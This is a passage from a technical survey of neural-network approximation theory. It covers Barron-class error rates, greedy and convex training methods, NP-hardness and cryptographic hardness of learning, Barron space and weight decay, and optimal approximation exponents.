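Take M orthonormal waves and let the target be the sum of L of them, each multiplied by v/L, so that the total output weight is v. The learner must work out which L waves are present. There are so many possible choices that identifying one takes about L log M units of information, as long as L is small compared with M. The target's average square is v²/L, so with noise of variance 1, N examples provide at most about Nv²/L units of information. If L is a little larger than v√(N/log M), the examples do not contain enough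 information, and the learner's squared error is of order

v²/L ≈ v √((log M)/N).

With d inputs and whole-number frequencies whose l1 norm is at most v₀, log M is at least v₀ log(1 + d/v₀) when d is larger than v₀. For fixed v₀ and very large d, the resulting lower bound matches the √((log d)/N) rate. The same lower bounds apply to step units and ramp-shaped sigmoids, because either kind of unit can build each wave with a limited total weight.

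### The minimax rate for spectral Barron classes

In 2026, Ma and Yang determined the minimax rate for classes defined directly by the Fourier transform. They require the integral of (1 + |ω|)^s |f̂(ω)| to be at most 1, where s > 0 is the smoothness, and s = 1 is close to Barron's original condition. The best possible squared error falls as

N^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for every method of estimation, and sparse deep ReLU networks that fit the examples best achieve the upper bound. Ma and Yang say that they know of no earlier bounds for learning these functions. Barron's 1994 theorem is one for s = 1, but its exponent of ½ is slightly too small.

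Another counting argument gives the exponent. About R^d waves have frequencies up to R. The target is a sum of randomly chosen waves from this set, each with a height of about R^(−s)/R^d so that the sum stays within the class. The squared size of the sum is about R^d × (R^(−s)/R^d)² = R^(−2s−d). The learner has to determine whether each of the R^d waves is included, and it receives about N × R^(−2s−d) units of information. The number of waves equals the amount of information when R = N^(1/(2d+2s)), and substituting this R into R^(−2s−d) gives the rate.

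For ordinary smoothness, where a function has s derivatives whose squares have a bounded average, the limit applies to the sum of the squared heights. The waves can then be much taller, and their sum has a squared size of about R^(−2s). The same calculation gives the classical rate N^(−2s/(2s+d)). For s = 1, the amount of data needed to halve the squared error, leaving out logarithms, is very different in the two cases:

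| Inputs | Barron class | Ordinary smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 64 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 2⁵¹, or about two million billion |

The exponent for the Barron class is always above ½, and for fixed s it approaches ½ as the number of inputs, d, grows. Barron's 1994 rate is therefore nearly the best possible for 100 inputs, but not for one or two.

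These results again describe rates. Ma and Yang's upper bound includes log N raised to a power of about 3.5 for s = 1 and d = 100. At 17 million examples this factor is about 20,000, and the bound is 4.5 if its constant is set to one. Every function in the class lies between −1 and 1, so always predicting zero has a squared error of at most 1. The bound falls below 1 only when N reaches about two billion. The constant in their lower bound also depends on d, but Ma and Yang do not specify how, so the exponent alone does not determine how the number of examples grows with the number of inputs. Barron's older bound is more informative on that question because its dependence on d is explicit.

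### Does the amount of data grow exponentially with the number of inputs?

Results like these are often summarized as showing that learning such functions avoids the curse of dimensionality. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (2025), for example, describes ReLU networks as having dimension-independent approximation rates and low statistical complexity for these functions. The summary is correct about the number of examples, but only if the constant stays moderate as d grows.

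The two products from the discussion of C_f show the difference. One is cos x₁ × … × cos x_d, and the other replaces each cosine with a two-term square wave. For each term of Barron's bound to be 0.1, with hidden constants set to one, the numbers of examples are:

| Inputs | Product of cosines | Product of two-term square waves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 million | 5.2 billion |
| 20 | 13 million | 60 trillion |
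| 40 | 120 million | 760 billion billion |

The first column grows roughly as d³ and the second grows exponentially. (These guarantees cover every input distribution. If the inputs are spread evenly over the cube, both products are so close to zero for large d that always predicting zero does better than the bound guarantees.) The theorem therefore shows that the data needed do not grow exponentially with dimension for a family of targets whose constants grow polynomially. It doesn't show this for smooth functions in general. A large constant also doesn't prove that a target needs this much data, since the bound is only an upper limit.

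A learner who knows an upper bound on C_f can choose n in advance, and one who doesn't can use the penalty. Neither needs to know the target's Fourier transform or the input distribution. This improves on the 1993 proof, which needed the target itself to draw the units.

The assumption about the training algorithm is much harder to satisfy. Every upper bound here assumes that the network minimizes the training error, with or without a penalty. Stopping within δ of the minimum adds only a constant times δ to the bound, but the theorems give no method for getting that close. With 1,000 units, 100 inputs and 17 million examples, nd log N is about 1.7 million, which means a list of roughly 10^723,000 networks. The examples are enough to identify a good network on this list, but no computer could check every one.

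Klusowski and Barron call the minimization highly non-convex and say it is unclear why gradient descent succeeds in practice. In *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (2024), McDonald and Barron write that no known optimization algorithm solves the minimization in a number of steps polynomial in N and d when there are fewer units than examples and the output weights scale as 1/n. For some targets with a small Barron constant, there are strong reasons to think no such algorithm exists.

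## 1988 to 2014: adding units one at a time, and the first proofs that training is hard

In 1993 Barron left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm provably finds accurate networks for this class. He did report that an algorithm Jones had published in 1992 can build the network one unit at a time and still reach a squared error of order 1/n. But choosing each unit is itself a hard search, and theorists had known since 1988 that training even two hidden units can be intractable.

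### The greedy algorithm

To keep the notation simple, suppose that f(0) = 0. By Barron's proof, f is then an average of steps of height v or −v, where v is at most 2rC_f. The algorithm uses all such steps, in every direction and position, as candidates:

1. Start with the candidate that has the smallest squared error.
2. Keep the current network fₙ₋₁. Find the candidate g and the weight α between 0 and 1 for which αfₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)g has the smallest squared error.
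3. Make this combination the new network fₙ and go back to step 2.

Each round adds one unit and multiplies all the earlier output weights by α. It never changes the earlier units' input weights or biases.

To see why the error falls as 1/n, let E be the squared error of the current network, and imagine drawing g at random from the distribution of steps whose average is f. The new network then differs from the target by

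α(fₙ₋₁ − f) + (1 − α)(g − f).

Squaring this and averaging gives α²E + (1 − α)²B, where B is the variance of a single draw and is at most v². The cross term vanishes because g averages to f. At least one candidate is no worse than the average, and the algorithm takes the best one, so its new error is at most α²E + (1 − α)²B for every α. Setting α = B/(B + E) turns this into BE/(B + E), which means that

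1/(new error) ≥ 1/E + 1/B.

Each added unit therefore raises the reciprocal of the error by at least 1/B. The error with one unit is at most B, so the error with n units is at most B/n. For cos πx, this guarantees an error of at most 0.625 with four units chosen greedily, whereas four units drawn at random meet that bound only on average.

Only the proof samples from the distribution of steps, so the algorithm doesn't need the target's Fourier transform. On N training inputs with noiseless responses, the squared error is the training error, which a learner can compute. Barron, Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *Approximation and Learning by Greedy Algorithms*, improved the convergence rates for several algorithms of this type and applied them to regression.

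The search in step 2 can also be slightly inexact. If the n-th round comes within 2B/(n(n + 1)) of the smallest possible error, the final bound only doubles, to 2B/n. But this tolerance shrinks quickly, to about 0.0002B by the hundredth unit.

A variant that Barron also describes looks for the unit that best matches the residuals, the parts of the responses that the current network has not yet explained. It maximizes

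| (1/N) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fₙ₋₁(Xᵢ)) φ(a · Xᵢ + b) |

over a and b, and then sets the output weight by ordinary least squares. One can go further and refit all the output weights after every new unit. *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm* (2021) proves faster rates for this version, but also shows that the variation norm of the resulting networks can grow without limit. That is a drawback for a learner, because the estimation bounds that ignore the number of units depend on keeping the total output weight small.

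### The search for one unit

The greedy algorithm searches for only one unit's input weights and bias at a time, which is why *Rates of Convex Approximation* calls such schemes especially attractive from a computational point of view. But with 100 inputs, each unit has 101 of these parameters, and trying 10 values for each would take 10¹⁰¹ trials per unit. Starting from a guess and adjusting the parameters step by step to reduce the error is much faster, but Barron warns that the error surface still has several local minima, so the search can stop at one that isn't the lowest.

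With step units and very few inputs, an exact search is feasible. For one input, there are only N + 1 positions where a step splits N examples differently. In 2005, Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues worked out the case of two inputs in *Convex Neural Networks*. When the examples are sorted along a given direction, a step in that direction can fall in any of N + 1 gaps. The order of the examples changes only when the direction turns past one along which two of them tie. There are at most N(N − 1)/2 such directions, so 1,000 examples leave about 500 million steps to check. For d inputs, the running time grows as N^d log N, and with 20 inputs and 1,000 examples, N^d is 10⁶⁰.

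The greedy algorithm keeps Barron's rate and reduces training to repeating one step, but that step still suffers from the curse of dimensionality, at least when done this way. The experiments in *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm* confirm the predicted rates for step units with two inputs, where the search is easy.

### Fitting a prescribed network is NP-complete

A completely different algorithm might avoid this search. J. Stephen Judd had already studied the training problem without assuming any particular algorithm. In *On the complexity of loading shallow neural networks* (1988), he formalized it as the loading problem, which is to decide whether a given network has any weights that produce the right output for every example on a list. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm for finding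 one would lead to polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems, such as the traveling salesman problem. Most theorists believe no such algorithm exists.

Judd also looked for networks that are easy to train. *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning* (1988) gives a polynomial-time method for shallow networks when a graph of how their parts interact is close enough to a tree. When the graph is a two-dimensional grid, the problem is NP-complete again. Judd's hard cases had irregular connections and a number of hidden units that grew with the number of inputs, so a simple, regular network might still have been easy to train.

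In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete for a network with two hidden threshold units and one threshold output unit, even when every input is 0 or 1 and the number of examples is only proportional to d. Their proof translates set splitting, another NP-complete problem, into a list of training examples. Set splitting is the problem of deciding whether some elements can be divided into two groups so that no subset on a given list lies entirely in one group.

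Take elements 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Putting element 2 in one group and elements 1 and 3 in the other splits both subsets. In the translation there is one input per element, and the examples are the origin, each single element and each subset. Suppose for now that the output unit computes AND, so an example is positive only if both hidden units are on:

| Example | Input | Label | Sum in unit A | Sum in unit B |
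|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 000 | + | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Element 1 | 100 | − | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Element 2 | 010 | − | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Element 3 | 001 | − | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 110 | + | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| {2, 3} | 011 | + | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A unit is on when its sum is positive. Unit A turns off for the group {2} because it gives element 2 a weight of −1 and the other elements a weight of 3, with a bias of ½. Unit B turns off for the group {1, 3} because it gives elements 1 and 3 a weight of −1 and element 2 a weight of 3, with the same bias. Every listed subset contains an element outside each group, and its weight of 3 keeps that group's unit on.

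The translation also works backwards. Suppose that some weights fit all the examples. The origin is positive, so each hidden unit has a positive bias b. If a unit is off for element i, the weight of that element must be below −b. If it were off for every element of a subset with k members, its sum for the subset would be below b − kb, which is at most zero, so it would be off for the subset too. But the subset is a positive example. Each unit therefore turns off a group of elements that contains no whole subset, and the two groups together solve the original problem. (If both units turn off the same element, it can go in either group.)

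If the subset {1, 3} is added, no weights fit the examples, because any division of three elements into two groups leaves two elements together. With 100 elements there are more than 10²⁹ divisions, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can always decide whether one of them works. The full proof adds three inputs and six examples to force the output unit to compute AND. Without them, the two hidden units could sometimes fit the labels in another way, for example by enclosing all the negative examples between two parallel planes.

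By contrast, linear programming can easily fit a single threshold unit whenever a perfect fit exists. Blum and Rivest also proved that training larger networks with an AND output is NP-complete, as long as the number of hidden units grows no faster than a power of d. They left the question open for sigmoid units but expected the same answer.

### Hard to fit does not mean hard to predict

The theorem applies to a learner that must use the prescribed network. Blum and Rivest give an example in which dropping that requirement makes the problem easy. Let the output be XOR, so that an example is positive when exactly one hidden unit is on, and let each input take three values instead of two. Fitting the network is again NP-complete. But exactly one unit is on when the two weighted sums have opposite signs, which means that their product

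(a · x + b)(a′ · x + b′)

is negative. Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. A single threshold unit that receives all of these as inputs can therefore fit the same examples, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. For 100 inputs this takes about 5,000 inputs in total, which is no obstacle.

Learning theorists call a method proper if its answer must have the same form as the target, and improper if it can return any function that is quick to compute. A user who only wants good predictions doesn't need a proper learner, so a proof that prediction is hard has to rule out every efficient method, including improper ones.

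A halfspace is the set of inputs for which a threshold unit is on, so an intersection of k halfspaces is the AND of k such units, which a network with k hidden threshold units and a threshold output can compute. Klivans and Sherstov's *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* shows that, for any fixed ε > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of d^ε halfspaces on d yes-or-no inputs, under every input distribution, would also solve a lattice problem that cryptographers widely believe to be hard. The problem is to find the shortest vector in a regular grid of points in many dimensions when it is much shorter than any vector in another direction. The result holds even if the learner's predictions are only slightly better than coin tosses. A companion theorem covers networks whose hidden and output units are all majority gates.

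The argument uses a public-key cryptosystem, in which anyone can encrypt a bit but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can encrypt as many random bits as they like, and each ciphertext paired with its bit is a training example for the decryption function. If a learner can predict the bit for a new ciphertext better than chance, it has broken the cryptosystem. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had introduced this link between learning and cryptography earlier.

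In one of the cryptosystems, due to Oded Regev, a ciphertext is a whole number W and the key is essentially a number h. The message is 0 if hW is within ¼ of a whole number, which is when cos(2πhW) is positive, and 1 otherwise. Since hW is a weighted sum of the binary digits of W, a single wave unit followed by a threshold would compute the decryption function exactly. If the key has 1,000 bits and decryption never fails, 100,000 examples are also enough to identify a good predictor. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate functions, and it is almost certain that every key that fits all the examples is right on at least 99% of new ciphertexts. The difficulty is in finding a good predictor from the examples, because doing so would break the code.

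An intersection of polynomially many halfspaces cannot compute the decryption function on all inputs, so Klivans and Sherstov choose input distributions for which it can. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) uses a similar idea that is easier to picture. The inputs lie in thin parallel layers stacked along a hidden direction, and the labels alternate from layer to layer. If z is the position along that direction, the condition (z − m)² > w² cuts out a negative layer at m. The square expands into a weighted sum of inputs and products of two inputs, plus a constant, so each condition becomes a halfspace once those products are added as inputs. Someone who knows the direction can read off the labels, but to anyone else the data look almost like noise.

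Tiegel's proof needs slightly more than log log d halfspaces, under a stronger assumption about lattice problems. When d, the number of inputs, is a million, log log d is below 3, but the theorem applies only as d grows without limit. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows that intersections can be hard to learn even when each halfspace depends on very few inputs. Its assumption is about learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations, which underlies much of lattice cryptography.

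Fitting examples with exactly two halfspaces is NP-complete, by the proof above, but this doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that predicts well by some other means. According to Tiegel, nobody has found such an algorithm or any real evidence that none exists. Alman and Patel (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm for two halfspaces whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in d, though the exponent is still √d times a power of log d.

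The cryptographic results also don't answer Barron's question, because their targets don't need to have a small Barron constant. Later work studied targets with a small constant, and *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) extended the hardness results to Gaussian inputs.

### Infinitely many units and a convex problem

In 2005 Bengio and colleagues proposed removing the local valleys altogether by giving the network every possible unit from the start. The input weights and biases then never change, and training only has to choose the output weights, nearly all of which should be zero. The learner minimizes

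training loss + λ Σ |cₖ|,

where the sum runs over all possible units. The network's output is linear in the cₖ, so this is a convex function of them for squared error and other common losses. Unlike in an ordinary network, the steps cannot move, so averaging the parameters of two solutions simply averages their functions.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with this penalty and a loss commonly used in classification, some optimal network has at most N + 1 units. A function's variation norm is the smallest total output weight that can produce it, so the penalty favors functions with a small variation norm. Squaring the output weights in the penalty would make the problem much easier by turning it into a kernel method. But a single ReLU unit generally has an infinite norm under the squared penalty, so the learner could no longer adapt its units to the target.

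*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) shows how much this adaptation can help. If the target depends on x only through s weighted sums, the bound on the excess prediction error falls as N^(−1/(s + 3)), up to a logarithmic factor. Without that structure, the exponent is −1/(d + 3). With 100 inputs and two relevant sums, the exponent improves from −1/103 to −1/5, even if the learner is not given the relevant sums in advance. But the bound assumes that the learner can solve the convex problem.

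The standard method for doing so, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, is nearly the same as the greedy algorithm. In round t, it finds the unit that best matches the residuals and mixes it into the current network with a weight of about 2/t. The gap between its training loss and the best possible loss falls as 1/t. Bengio and colleagues also give a test for when to stop. Giving a new unit a small output weight c reduces the loss by about c times the unit's match with the residuals, but adds λc to the penalty. If no unit has a match above λ and the existing output weights are already optimal, no small change helps, and because the problem is convex, this means the network is optimal. But to apply the test, the algorithm again has to find the best unit among all possible ones.

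For threshold units, choosing the best unit to add means finding the halfspace that best separates the examples with positive residuals from those with negative ones, with large residuals counting more. A perfect separation is easy to find if one exists, but it rarely does, and the search becomes hard as soon as the best halfspace makes a few mistakes. Bach cites a theorem of Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra that it is NP-hard to distinguish a set of points that some halfspace classifies with 99% accuracy from one on which no halfspace exceeds 51%. An efficient algorithm therefore cannot guarantee a unit whose match to the residuals is within a constant factor of the best. The same is true for ReLU units.

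The step becomes easy for the activation function φ(t) = t². A unit's match with the residuals is then a quadratic function of a, so an eigenvector calculation gives the best a of a given length. But t² is a polynomial, and these networks can compute only quadratic functions of the inputs, so they are not universal.

Bach tried to replace the search for a unit with easier convex problems. The resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee requires a number of examples exponential in d, so the curse of dimensionality now affects the amount of data instead of the computation. Bach left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can avoid needing exponentially many examples.

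### Real data and wider networks

An NP-hardness proof shows that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm succeeds on every list of examples. The lists it constructs encode puzzles that few real datasets resemble. Blum and Rivest pointed out that when one network is hard to train on some data, a different network or a different encoding of the inputs might make training easy. Practitioners do roughly this when they use far more units than the target seems to need.

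Bengio and colleagues started from the conjecture, which they did not prove, that training such networks is unlikely to get stuck when they have many units. Training gets stuck only where the error surface curves upward in every direction, and with so many units, at least one of them probably offers a way to reduce the error. In experiments with two inputs, where they could compute the true optimum, replacing the exact search for each unit with a standard convex approximation sometimes gave poor results. The network came close to the optimum when they also adjusted all the existing units by gradient descent after each addition.

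Later experience mostly supports the conjecture. Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, report that gradient descent consistently reaches an error close to zero when the data come from a network with random weights, and that the error is smaller and training is faster when the trained network has many more units than the one that generated the data. They also prove guarantees for some wide networks.

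Using more units gets around Blum and Rivest's theorem, which concerns one small network, but not Klivans and Sherstov's, which holds even if the learner may return a network of any polynomial size or any other function that is quick to compute. Their hard targets are not rare within the family, because breaking the cryptosystem for even a modest fraction of random keys would solve the lattice problem in the worst case. The only way around their result is to assume something about the target or the input distribution that excludes such functions. Real data may well satisfy such an assumption, but it does not follow from universality or the number of hidden units.

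## 2018 to 2026: redefining the class of functions, and the best possible rates

A finite Barron constant guarantees a squared error of order 1/n, but many functions with an infinite constant, such as a single ReLU unit, are also easy to approximate. The tent function, which is 1 − |x| between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, equals

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

so a network with three units computes it exactly. But the amounts of its waves fall off only as 1/ω², so amount times frequency falls off as 1/ω, and the total diverges. Changing the function outside some interval doesn't help, because a finite constant guarantees a continuous slope and the tent has a corner at 0. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*, use this example to argue that a Fourier condition leaves out much of what networks can approximate.

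The alternative is to define the class of functions through the units, using the variation norm, which already appeared in the convex training problem of 2005.

### The variation norm

Take ReLU units whose weight vector a has length 1 and whose bias lies in a fixed range, wide enough to put a corner anywhere in the domain. Without the limit on length, a tiny output weight on a huge a would count as small. Now write the target as

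f(x) = ∫ ReLU(a · x + b) dν(a, b),

where the signed measure ν spreads positive and negative output weight over the units. A finite network is the case where ν sits on n points. Many measures can give the same function. For example, units aligned with the coordinate axes can build x₁² + x₂² on a disk, and so can units aligned with any rotated pair of axes. The variation norm V is the smallest total weight, counting negative weight as positive, among all measures that give f.

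The 1/n bound now has a one-line proof. Since f is an average of units multiplied by V or −V, the average of n random draws from them has an expected squared error of at most V²M²/n, where M is the largest value of a unit on the domain.

Conversely, E and Wojtowytsch show that if networks whose total output weight never exceeds V converge to a function, that function's variation norm is also at most V. So the norm is finite exactly when networks with bounded total weight can approximate the function as closely as desired. The Fourier condition has no such converse, and the tent is a counterexample.

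E, Ma and Wu named this class Barron space. *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* (2019) says the name honors Barron, who had not defined the space himself. Their norm measures the size of the vector a by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and it also counts the bias. These choices change the norm by at most a constant factor for a given number of inputs. The name causes some confusion because other papers call the Fourier class "spectral Barron space", which is a different space that does not contain the tent function, although Barron space does.

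Barron space is also related to kernel methods. Each probability distribution over hidden units defines a kernel method that favors functions whose output weights have a small mean square under that distribution. E and Wojtowytsch show that a function's Barron norm is the smallest root-mean-square output weight needed to represent it, over all such distributions. The distribution can therefore differ for each target function, whereas a kernel method uses one fixed in advance.

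### How the Fourier class fits inside

Barron's proof shows that f − f(0) has a variation norm of at most 2rC_f when the units are steps. ReLU units need a stronger condition, because the slope of a wave changes at a rate proportional to the square of its frequency. In general, let ReLU^k be the activation function that raises the ReLU's output to the power k, with k = 0 meaning a step. Siegel and Xu state that the variation norm for ReLU^k is at most a constant times

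∫ (1 + |ω|)^(k+1) |f̂(ω)| dω,

and that the reverse inequality fails.

The variation norm can be finite even when the Barron constant is infinite. One example is the distance from the origin, |x|, whose Barron constant is infinite because of the corner at the origin. The average of ReLU(a · x) over all unit vectors a depends only on |x|, by symmetry, and doubles when x doubles, so it is a multiple of |x|. Hence |x| is a constant times an average of ReLU units. For d inputs the constant is about √(2πd), so with 100 inputs the variation norm is at most about 25.

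For this target, the random draw works better than the general bound suggests. A random unit, multiplied by the constant, has a mean square of about 2πd × |x|²/(2d) = π|x|². Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of about 2.14|x|². On the unit ball, n random units have an expected squared error of at most about 2.14/n, whatever the number of inputs. With a hundred units, this bound is about 0.02, while the 1993 theorem gives no guarantee for this target.

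### Curved creases

The new class still leaves out some simple functions. One example is the distance from a point in the plane to the unit circle. This function has a crease along the circle, where its slope jumps.

A ReLU unit has its corner along a straight line, so only units whose lines pass through a given point of the circle can contribute to the jump in slope there. The slope along the circle does not jump, so these lines must be tangent to it. Each point has its own tangent, and by symmetry every tangent requires the same positive amount of output weight. There are infinitely many tangents, so the total weight is infinite, and so is the variation norm.

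E and Wojtowytsch prove more generally that the points where a function in Barron space is not differentiable always lie in a countable collection of flat pieces, such as points, lines and planes. This gives a quick test for membership, which the distance from any curved surface fails. By the universality theorem, networks can still approximate such a function, but the converse above implies that their total output weight must grow without limit as the error goes to zero. The estimation bounds that depend on this weight therefore get worse as the approximation improves.

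### Why weight decay penalizes the variation norm

The variation norm may look like a theorist's invention, but a common training method already penalizes it. Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. Since ReLU(tz) = t ReLU(z) for every t > 0, we can multiply a unit's input weights and bias by t and divide its output weight c by t without changing the function. The unit's share of the penalty, leaving out λ, becomes

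½ (c²/t² + t²|a|²).

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, and it then equals |c||a|. For example, a unit with c = 8 and |a| = 2 gives ½(64 + 4) = 34. Rescaling with t = 2 makes both sizes 4 and lowers the value to the minimum, ½(16 + 16) = 16 = 8 × 2.

When each unit is scaled to minimize its sum of squared weights, half the total sum of squares equals Σ|cₖ||aₖ|, the total output weight after each aₖ has been scaled to length 1. With an unlimited number of units, minimizing the training error with weight decay is therefore the same as minimizing it with a penalty of λ times the variation norm. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, describe learning with such a penalty as a search over all functions for one that can be represented with small weights. They leave the biases out of the penalty, so rescaling a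 bias doesn't change it. If the penalty includes the biases, the length of the combined list (a, b) replaces |a|.

The equivalence depends on penalizing both layers. Freezing the input weights and penalizing only the squares of the output weights would give a kernel method, as Bengio and colleagues had noted. The equivalence also applies only to the minimum. In a finite network with adjustable units, the problem is still nonconvex, and weight decay doesn't guarantee that training finds the function with the smallest penalized error.

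For sigmoid or tanh units, rescaling changes the function, so the argument fails. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, warn that a norm based on the sizes of the weights can break down for such units. They instead multiply the size of each unit's output weight by φ(|a|₁ + |b|), where φ is an increasing function that grows at least as fast as the activation function. A faster-growing φ penalizes steep units more, and Lu and Zhang prove that, for a smooth enough activation function, this gives every function in the class more bounded derivatives. Their definition covers most earlier ones, including the Fourier class and Barron space. In their experiments, changing φ while keeping the same activation function made the trained networks smoother or rougher.

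### What the penalty measures with one input

With a single input, each ReLU unit bends the function at one point and changes its slope there by |c||a|. A network's cost is therefore at least the total change in slope, ∫|f″(x)| dx. This is also nearly enough, since any function on the interval from 0 to 1 with a second derivative satisfies

f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)x + ∫ f″(t) ReLU(x − t) dt,

where t runs from 0 to 1. E and Wojtowytsch use this identity to show that the one-dimensional Barron space consists of the functions whose slope changes by a finite total amount. It is the ReLU version of the staircase identity in Barron's proof, in which the total rise and fall of the function took the place of the total change in slope.

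Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The parabola x(2 − x) passes through all of them, but its slope goes from 2 to −2, so it costs at least 4. The network

1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)

also passes through them, along two straight lines, and costs 2 if the constant is free. Nothing can cost less, because the slope must average 1 on the first interval and −1 on the second. Weight decay thus favors functions with little total bending, but it doesn't object to sharp corners.

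Ongie, Soudry and Srebro (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extend the result of Savarese and colleagues to several inputs. They replace the second derivative with the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in all d directions, raised to the power (d + 1)/2. They then apply the Radon transform, which integrates the result over every hyperplane. Up to a constant, each integral is the density of output weight on units whose corner lies along that hyperplane. Integrating the absolute values over all hyperplanes gives the norm. With one input, the power is 1 and a hyperplane is a single point, so the norm is again ∫|f″|. With three inputs, one applies the Laplacian twice and integrates over planes. Ma and Yang also credit Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak with characterizing the classes for ReLU^k through the Radon transform.

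The formula shows how dimension matters. Ongie and colleagues prove that the norm is finite for any function with more than d + 1 derivatives whose absolute values have finite integrals, which is a demanding condition when d is 100. As with the Fourier condition, having many derivatives is sufficient but not necessary. The function that gives the distance from the origin is far from satisfying the condition on a ball, but its norm there is still moderate.

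### The best possible exponent

If the variation norm for ReLU^k is at most 1, how fast can the squared error fall? Maurey's random draw gives 1/n. Siegel and Xu determined the exact order for networks with bounded output weights, which is

n^(−1 − (2k+1)/d).

| Activation function | Exponent of 1/n, 1 input | 10 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step (k = 0) | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| ReLU (k = 1) | 4 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
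| Squared ReLU (k = 2) | 6 | 1.5 | 1.05 |

The improvement over 1/n comes from spreading the draws out. A direction and a bias take d numbers to specify, so we can sort the units into n groups within which these numbers differ by at most about δ = n^(−1/d). If we draw one unit from each group, only the differences within groups contribute to the variance. Two steps whose numbers differ by δ disagree only in a thin band or wedge of inputs, so their squared distance is about δ. Multiplying this by the usual 1/n gives a variance of about n^(−1−1/d). Spreading also explains why the evenly placed steps for cos πx did much better than the average random draw.

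Yuly Makovoz used such grouping for step-like units in the 1990s. For ReLU units, the squared distance within a group is about δ², which gives a rate of only n^(−1−2/d). Siegel and Xu improve this rate by noticing that a unit is almost a fixed combination of a few of its neighbors, just as a smooth curve is almost a polynomial over a short interval. They include those neighbors in the network and use random sampling only to approximate the remainder, whose square is about δ^(2k+1).

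The lower bound comes from constructing many nearly orthogonal functions in the class, as Barron did with waves. No network of this type with bounded output weights can achieve a better exponent, and neither can any other method whose parameters must depend continuously on the target.

The 1/n rate is therefore nearly the best possible in high dimension. With 1,000 ReLU units, the extra factor is 1,000^0.3, or about 8, for 10 inputs, but only 1.23 for 100 inputs. These figures ignore the constants, which Siegel and Xu warn may be quite large.

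In 2021, *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* listed two main open problems: measures of error other than the squared error, and deeper networks. Mao and Xu (2026) report in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that researchers have since proved the same rate for the largest error on the cube. For deeper networks, Ma and Yang showed that, for functions in the Fourier class with the integral of (1 + |ω|)|f̂(ω)| at most 1, deep ReLU networks with S nonzero parameters achieve a squared error of order S^(−1−2/d), up to logarithmic factors. With 10 inputs the exponent is 1.2, compared with about 1.09 in the earlier bound they cite for a single hidden layer of ReLUs. With 100 inputs the exponents are 1.02 and 1.01, so depth makes little difference to the guaranteed rate on this class.

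### Counting bits instead of parameters

All these rates count units or parameters, but a parameter can hold an unlimited amount of information. Mao and Xu give an extreme example, the function

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊·⌋ rounds down to a whole number. With only three parameters, it can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as desired. The rounding divides the interval into pieces numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The numbers cos 0, cos 1, cos 2, … have no exact whole-number relations among them, so some enormous θ₂ turns all of them at once into almost any desired list of angles. The outer cosine converts the angles into heights, and θ₁ scales them.

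Mao and Xu do not count the bits needed in this example, but the calculation is simple. A staircase with 100 pieces and 10 possible heights for each can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, so the three parameters together need at least 332 bits to distinguish them. Storing each height separately takes 4 bits per piece, or 400 in total. The formula saves little storage because θ₂ contains the whole list of heights.

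Metric entropy measures the size of a class by how accurately its functions can be stored in a given number of bits. With m bits, one can identify any entry on a list of 2^m functions. The metric entropy at m bits is the largest distance from any function in the class to the nearest entry, when the list is chosen to make that distance as small as possible. (For the numbers from 0 to 1, the best list is evenly spaced, and the distance is 2^(−m−1).) No method can store every function in the class in m bits with a smaller worst-case error. Barron used the same kind of list in 1994 to bound the estimation error, and both calculations ignore the time needed to find the best entry.

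For functions with a bounded ReLU^k variation norm, Siegel and Xu found that the squared distance is of order m^(−1−(2k+1)/d), which is the network's rate with m in place of n. For the Fourier class with weight (1 + |ω|)^(k+1), the squared distance is smaller by a factor of about m^(1/d), apart from constants and logarithms. With 100 inputs (d) and a million bits (m), that factor is only 1.15.

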